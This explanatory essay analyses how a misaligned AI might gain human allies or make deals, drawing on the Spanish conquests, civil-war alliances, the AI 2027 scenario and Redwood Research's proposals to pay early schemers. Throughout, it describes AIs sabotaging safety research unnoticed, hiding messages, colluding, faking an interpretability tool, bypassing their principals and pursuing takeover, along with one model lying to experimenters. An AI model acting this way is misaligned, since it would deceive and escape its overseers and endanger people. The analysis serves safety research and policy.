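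Disease is a poor explanation for the alliance with Tlaxcala, however. Tlaxcala joined Cortés in September 1519, before the smallpox epidemic began in 1520. The disease then weakened both sides and killed Maxixcatzin, Cortés's strongest supporter in Tlaxcala. In his earlier *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Restall attributes Spanish victories mostly to a combination of disease, native disunity and metal weapons. On this account, alliances were very important but not sufficient.

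The choice of cases is a more serious problem, because many similar ventures failed. Kokotajlo denied picking only successes, on the grounds that three men from one small region defeated three separate powers within a few decades. In his talk, he guessed that between six and twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida, and four survived. The East India Company went to war with the Mughal Empire in 1686, lost, and had to beg the emperor's pardon and pay a fine. It had far more success in the 1750s, when the empire had broken into rival states.

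These failures suggest that a small force does best where the locals are already divided. Three conquests are enough to refute the claim that a conqueror must begin with more power than everyone else combined. But they don't show how likely a weak conqueror is to win, because nobody has counted how often local groups refused an outsider's offer and destroyed the outsider.

### Groups that change sides in civil wars

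Civil wars provide a larger and less selective sample. Fotini Christia's *Alliance Formation in Civil Wars* (2012) examines Afghanistan and Bosnia in detail and tests the results on 53 civil wars with more than two parties. Christia found that relative power explained alliances better than shared ethnicity or religion. Armed groups want to be on the winning side, but in a small coalition, as Riker's size principle predicts. They also avoid partners strong enough to ignore them after victory. Their leaders justify each alliance in terms of identity, and find new justifications when they change sides.

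In Afghanistan, the Uzbek general Abdul Rashid Dostum allied with the Tajik commander Ahmad Shah Massoud in 1992. Two years later he attacked Kabul alongside Gulbuddin Hekmatyar, Massoud's Pashtun rival. In 1996, after the Taliban captured Kabul, Dostum and Massoud joined forces again. In Bosnia, Croats and Bosniaks fought together against the Serbs in 1992, fought each other in 1993 and reunited in 1994. One group of Bosniaks, under Fikret Abdić, sided with the Serbs against the Bosniak-led government.

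If human factions treated an AI like another armed group, Christia's findings suggest that an AI of moderate strength would find allies most easily. A faction would welcome the AI's help while the AI was too weak to dominate its partners, but would be more likely to return to its human rivals once the AI looked able to win alone. Dostum's return to Massoud is an encouraging precedent, although it came only after the Taliban had taken the capital. An AI that grew faster than the Taliban might leave human factions no time to reconcile.

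Other research gives power a smaller role. Emily Gade and colleagues, in *Networks of Cooperation* (2019), found that similar ideology was the main predictor of which rebel groups worked together in the Syrian civil war. That might make an AI with alien goals an unattractive partner, unless it could pass for a supporter of the faction's cause. Lee Seymour's *Why Factions Switch Sides in Civil Wars* (2014), a study of Sudan, instead emphasises local rivalries and patronage. Factions changed sides to gain money, weapons and an advantage over their neighbours, which are among the things an AI could most easily supply.

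### When an AI would be in Cortés's position

Cortés needed allies partly because he could not safely wait for a stronger army. His expedition was illegal, and the Spanish authorities sent a force twice as large as his to arrest him. If he had waited, another Spaniard might have conquered Mexico first. Similarly, an AI that expected rival AIs to overtake it might try to seize data centres while it was still too weak to beat humanity alone, and human allies could give it the strength it lacked.

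Such an early attempt could also fail. The Mexica nearly destroyed the Spaniards in 1520 and might have succeeded with Tlaxcala's help. Later expeditions would probably have followed, but by then the Mexica would have known more about their opponents. Humans who defeated a premature attempt by one AI might likewise have time to prepare for the next.

An AI in a hurry might use terror as well as rewards. In October 1519 Cortés's men and their Tlaxcalan allies massacred people in Cholula, which warned other cities against resisting. A far stronger AI would need terror and rewards less, so the conquests are most relevant to an AI of intermediate strength. The contest model also left the most room for a deal with such an AI.

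The analogy may overstate an AI's advantage in experience. Kokotajlo attributed the conquistadors' diplomatic skill to practice. The Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands and much of the Caribbean, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés, while the Incas had never dealt with Europeans. No AI would have taken over a world before, although Kokotajlo thinks superior intelligence might make up for that. Human governments would also know the history of such conquests. Japan's leaders in the 1850s faced Western powers with better ships and guns, but they had heard about China's defeat in the First Opium War, and Japan kept its independence. When the Tlaxcalans debated Cortés's offer, they had no such warning and could judge him only by a few days of fighting.

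## Whether an AI would side with humans instead

In the discussion so far, only the AI has made bids, and there has been only one AI. Both assumptions may be wrong. In the three-player majority game, A can bid for the AI's help just as the AI can bid for A's. There may also be several misaligned AIs, each wanting the prize for itself. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a hypothetical race in which the leading American company has two rivals only a month behind it. If there are several misaligned AIs, humans might persuade one to betray the others.

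### Why an AI might inform on the others

In July 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, published a response to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which misaligned AIs take over the world in one of two endings. Kokotajlo reposted the response on LessWrong as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), and AI risk researchers Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden argued there about which side an AI would choose.

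Finnveden expected that if there were several superintelligences and all were misaligned, they would coordinate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Davidson asked why they would collude with each other rather than with a human group. A single AI that approached humans could inform on all the others.

Suppose three AIs plan a takeover that has a 60 per cent chance of success and would give them 100 units of resources to split equally. Each can expect 20 units on average. If humans promise 30 units to an AI that informs on the others, and it thinks they are 80 per cent likely to keep the promise, it can expect 24 units from informing. Humans could offer far less to an AI with diminishing returns to resources, meaning that each extra unit matters less to it than the one before. An AI that could do everything it wanted with 1 unit would compare an 80 per cent chance of getting that unit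 from humans with a 60 per cent chance of getting it from the takeover.

Humans can also exploit distrust among the AIs, much as an AI can exploit distrust between A and B. Suppose humans credibly promise a payoff of 5 to any AI that informs on the others, and the plot fails if any AI informs. An AI that keeps quiet gets 20 only if the other two also keep quiet, so it should inform unless it is at least 25 per cent sure that they will. Larger plots are harder to keep secret if each AI decides independently. But Abram Demski pointed out in the same discussion that companies train their AIs with similar methods and data, so AIs from different companies may behave alike.

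Davidson thought humans could make more credible promises than AIs, because humans have legal institutions they are committed to upholding, whereas AIs plotting a takeover are preparing to break the law and deceive people. He compared the plotters to revolutionaries who turn on each other after undermining the rule of law.

Finnveden favoured offering deals to AIs, but did not expect the deals to prevent a takeover reliably. He thought humans were unlikely to offer a large share of all future resources, and noted that giving up that much would itself be a serious loss. Even if generous offers could prevent a takeover, he put the chance that humans would make them below 50 per cent. He also expected the AIs to arrange for each of them to keep some bargaining power after the takeover, so that none had to rely on the others' promises.

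Davidson accepted that superintelligent AIs would eventually become competent enough to make useful deals, while humans might not, but argued that only a few people would have to agree to pay an AI. Finnveden answered that a few individuals could hardly give an AI lasting legal rights, or weapons to enforce its claims, without a government's support. An AI with modest wants might be happy with a large amount of Bitcoin.

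Humans would also have to decide whether to believe the informer. Finnveden thought that above some level of AI capability, humans would probably be unable to judge arguments about which AIs were misaligned. Davidson replied that some evidence might still be easy to understand, such as an AI trying to copy itself out of its company. But the accused AIs could make accusations of their own, and an informer might accuse a harmless AI to get rid of a rival.

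Another reader, GideonF, suggested that an AI might fight alongside humans against two other AIs in return for 80 per cent of the future. Thane Ruthenis objected that a superintelligence would break such a deal once humans stopped being useful. This is a strong objection to a military alliance, but a weaker one if the AI only has to hand over evidence, because humans can check some kinds of evidence before they give the AI anything in return.

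### Whether selfish AIs would unite anyway

Some writers on AI risk argue that AIs with conflicting goals would still prefer each other to humans as partners. The AIs could exchange proposals far faster than humans could follow, and hide messages in ordinary text or code. If they could read each other's code, they could build a joint successor to pursue a weighted mixture of their goals, and each could check the weight given to its own goals before giving up any power. Humans could not check the successor this way, so they could not join on equal terms.

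A joint successor would largely solve the problem that A faces when a victorious AI no longer needs it. But while the AIs were building the successor, each could try to secretly give its own goals extra weight. Fast communication makes a deal between AIs easier to reach but no more valuable, so an AI that can negotiate with its rivals in seconds can still accept a better offer that humans take a week to draft.

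Critics point to colonial history, in which rival European powers fought each other and local peoples took sides. Critics also doubt that every AI would be wholly misaligned. AIs that partly shared human goals would have a reason to side with humans, which would leave the other AIs in an alliance of convenience. A company can also run an AI so that it handles each request separately and remembers nothing afterwards, which would make plotting much harder.

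The economist Robin Hanson has also doubted that future conflicts would divide humans from AIs. In his 2009 blog post *Prefer Law to Values*, he argued that peace depends more on a law that everyone can accept than on shared values. If AIs settled disputes among themselves under the same property law that protected humans, robbing humans could put the AIs' own property at risk. That protection would weaken if the AIs could write a separate law for themselves.

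In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein suggests ways to make it harder for AIs to act together. In an example he takes from the strategist Thomas Schelling, a mob of twenty fails to overpower one man with six bullets because its members cannot coordinate. AIs with very different designs might have the same difficulty. Goldstein also suggests giving each AI a strong national identity, so that it identifies with its own state rather than with other AIs. This could make a war between humans and AIs less likely, but it would also give A and B each a powerful ally against the other.

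### Paying early AIs to help

An offer is most likely to succeed with an AI that has little hope of winning. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) is about misaligned AIs that secretly work against their developers but have less than about a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future. In its fictional scenario, a model called CoCo-Q sabotages safety research in March 2028 when it can do so unnoticed, but never attempts a takeover because it knows it would fail. A more capable successor, CoCo-R, arrives that December, and an AI takeover eventually follows.

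Humans might have prevented this by paying CoCo-Q for its help. It could have stopped its sabotage, given honest research advice, demonstrated its own misalignment, reported security weaknesses and revealed the signals its copies used to collude. In return, its developer would have donated money to a foundation whose trustees represented the AI's interests. Once humans had checked some of its work, the AI could have spent part of the money on anything harmless, such as a favourite cause or computing time to think about its own values. Most of the money would have stayed in escrow until humans had better tools for judging whether the AI had kept the bargain.

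An early schemer has poor alternatives to siding with humans because newer models will soon replace it. It would gain from a later AI only if that AI won and either shared its goals or rewarded it. Models from different training runs may have different goals, and developers could increase the differences by changing the training data. The early AI cannot negotiate with a successor that does not exist yet. It could try to shape the successor's goals, but it would have to do so secretly, and its own developers failed to shape its goals despite having far more freedom to experiment. Redwood Research compares the early AI's position to that of someone who betrays a besieged city hoping the conquering army will reward him.

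Suppose an early AI has a 1 per cent chance of ending up with the whole prize of 100, and its help would reduce the risk of a later takeover by 5 percentage points. Refusing is then worth 1 to the AI, and its help is worth 5 to humans. Even if the AI thinks there is only a one in four chance that humans will keep their promise, a promise of slightly more than 4 is enough to persuade it to help. An AI with a 50 per cent chance of taking over would want more than 50 even if it trusted humans completely, unless it had diminishing returns to resources.

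The AIs most likely to accept a deal therefore have modest or easily satisfied wants. One might care about its own well-being, or about a cause such as animal welfare. The AI must also be able to keep the deal. An AI usually forgets a negotiation when the conversation ends, so Redwood Research proposes training it on documents that describe the agreement. Some AIs might accept without having anything to offer, since a model that had never schemed could still say that it had. Payment would have to depend on whether the AI was really scheming and could help.

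### An offer to Claude 3 Opus

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic have tried such a deal on a small scale. According to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, they tested whether Claude 3 Opus would stop lying to experimenters if it could object to tasks. In one version, they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes the model chose if it objected. Claude took the deal more than 75 per cent of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000 on its behalf.

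But the money changed Claude's behaviour no more than did the chance to take its objection directly to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. The result suggests that a model may be more honest when it has an approved way to disagree, but it is weak evidence that money can buy an AI's loyalty. Claude gave up no chance of power, and nobody asked it to inform on another AI.

Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at Redwood Research, thinks it does not matter whether an AI has inner experiences, so long as it acts as if it can make deals. She worries more that AIs will not believe the offers. Researchers often place models in fictional situations without telling them, so a model may mistake a real offer for another test. Finnveden and two collaborators have proposed that companies attach a credible "honest" tag to genuine offers and compensate AIs that they deceive in safety tests.

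Rewarding an AI for confessing to bad behaviour could also encourage that behaviour. Transformer gives the example of a $5,000 payment for each piece of evidence of past scheming, which an AI could take as a reason to scheme and keep evidence of it. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that developers may modify an AI or never release it if it reveals that it is misaligned, so the payment also has to make up for that risk.

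### When a faction thinks it has hired the AI

Davidson points out that only a few people need to agree to a deal. But those people are a faction too, and they may want the AI's help against other humans. A state or company could use an AI against a rival without suspecting that the AI had changed sides.

Suppose A and B could sign a treaty to halt their AI projects and would then expect 50 each. A could instead use its AI to defeat B. If the AI were loyal, A would get 90 and B would get 10, but a misaligned AI would take everything. A does better by rejecting the treaty if it thinks the AI is more than 56 per cent likely to be loyal. At 80 per cent, A expects 72 and B expects 8, so humans together lose 20 compared with the treaty. A misaligned AI could therefore get A to reject the treaty just by seeming trustworthy, without offering A a share of anything.

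The race ending of *AI 2027* follows a similar logic. Researchers at OpenBrain, the leading American company, find signs that its model Agent-4 is misaligned. China's leading company, DeepCent, is only two months behind, and a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using the model. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 builds a tool that appears to read AI models' thoughts. The tool is accurate in every test but falsely shows Agent-5's own thoughts to be harmless.

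Agent-5 then offers the committee profitable products, help with weapons research, untraceable cyberattacks on China and victory in the arms race, and the committee gives it more autonomy. China's leader, frightened by evidence of misalignment, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause, but the American president refuses because his side is winning. Agent-5 also trades favours among officials, for example by telling one official what a senator wants in return for supporting that official's agenda. None of these people thinks they are making a deal with an enemy of humanity.

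The American and Chinese AIs later bargain with each other, bypassing the people they work for. In the race ending, their settlement leads to a joint AI called Consensus-1, which takes control of the world and kills everyone. Kokotajlo wrote in the comments that he imagined the leading AIs and their companies absorbing or crushing competitors until only two centres of power remained. If those two could make a deal, they could exclude the rest of the world.

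In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain recognises that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down. DeepCent's AI is still misaligned, and it betrays the Chinese government, which thought the AI was working for it, by making a secret bargain with a safer American AI. For the Americans, this is close to the kind of deal Davidson had in mind.

The scenario is a forecast told as a story, and Kokotajlo expects real events to be messier. It may also understate how hard it would be for the two AIs to agree, since they face many of the same trust problems as A and the AI. The decision to reject the pause is more plausible, because it requires only ordinary rivalry and overconfidence in a useful AI.

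### A peace between the AI and all of humanity

The AI and humanity as a whole could both avoid the losses of a war if they could sign a settlement. Goldstein applies the bargaining model of war to this case. Suppose each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning and a war would destroy a fifth of the prize. Each side can then expect 40 per cent of the prize from fighting, so both would do better with any division that gives each of them more than that.

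No deal is possible if both sides are too optimistic about winning. If humans think they have an 80 per cent chance, they will want at least 64. If the AI thinks it has a 60 per cent chance, it will want at least 48, for a total of 112. Goldstein expects such disagreements because AI capabilities are hard to measure, the two sides may analyse evidence differently, and there has never been a war between humans and AIs to learn from. He also expects many humans to underestimate AIs.

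Promises to keep the peace would be hard to believe if the AI were growing stronger. Some compromises would also change the balance of power, because accepting an off-switch would weaken the AI, and letting the AI improve itself would leave humans weaker in comparison. Limiting a war could be hard too. Human enemies can agree to spare each other's cities because both have cities to lose, but an AI may have no cities or civilians. Goldstein suggests measuring AI capabilities better, limiting their growth, and perhaps giving AIs their own territory, such as Antarctica.

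Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) models the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone.

| | The AI attacks | The AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, the AI 0 |
| Humans leave the AI alone | Humans 0, the AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Attacking is better for each side whatever the other does, so both attack and each get a payoff of 1,000, although both would prefer peace. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to own property and make contracts, so that trade makes peace more valuable. If trade raised the value of peace to 6,000 each, neither side would gain by attacking a peaceful partner. But each would still attack if it thought the other was more than 50 per cent likely to attack.

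The proposal works differently if states grant the rights separately. State A could offer an AI property rights that state B refuses to grant, which would give the AI a reason to move its servers and money to A. A might describe this as a step towards peace with AIs, but it would also be a side payment for the AI's help against B. If B feared losing the AI's business or protection, B might offer more generous rights with fewer safeguards.

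Goldstein's model also changes if A and B can each make a separate deal with the AI. Suppose A, B and the AI are equally strong, and any two of them have an 80 per cent chance of beating the third, as under the contest function with k = 2. If the prize is worth 100 and a war would destroy a fifth of it, two partners fighting the third can expect 64 between them, and the third can expect 16. A united humanity could therefore settle with the AI on any division that gives the AI between 16 and 36.

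If humanity cannot sign as one party, the AI and A can also threaten to fight B. They will accept a settlement only if it gives them at least 64 between them, which limits B to 36. The AI and B can limit A to 36 in the same way, which leaves at least 28 for the AI. The table gives the AI's share in settlements that leave no player or pair better off fighting. The figures follow from these assumptions and do not come from a published source.

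| Share of the prize that a war destroys | The AI's share if humanity signs as one | The AI's share if A and B can deal separately |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 to 28 | No settlement is safe |
| 20% | 16 to 36 | 28 to 36 |
| 30% | 14 to 44 | 14 to 44 |

When war is very destructive, division among humans makes no difference, because nobody gains enough from fighting. When war destroys less than a sixth of the prize, a united humanity could still make peace with the AI, but every three-way settlement leaves some pair with a reason to break it. At levels of destruction between these two, A and B could make peace separately but might have to give up more. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, for example, an enforceable agreement to negotiate with the AI only together could let them keep as much as 12 more.
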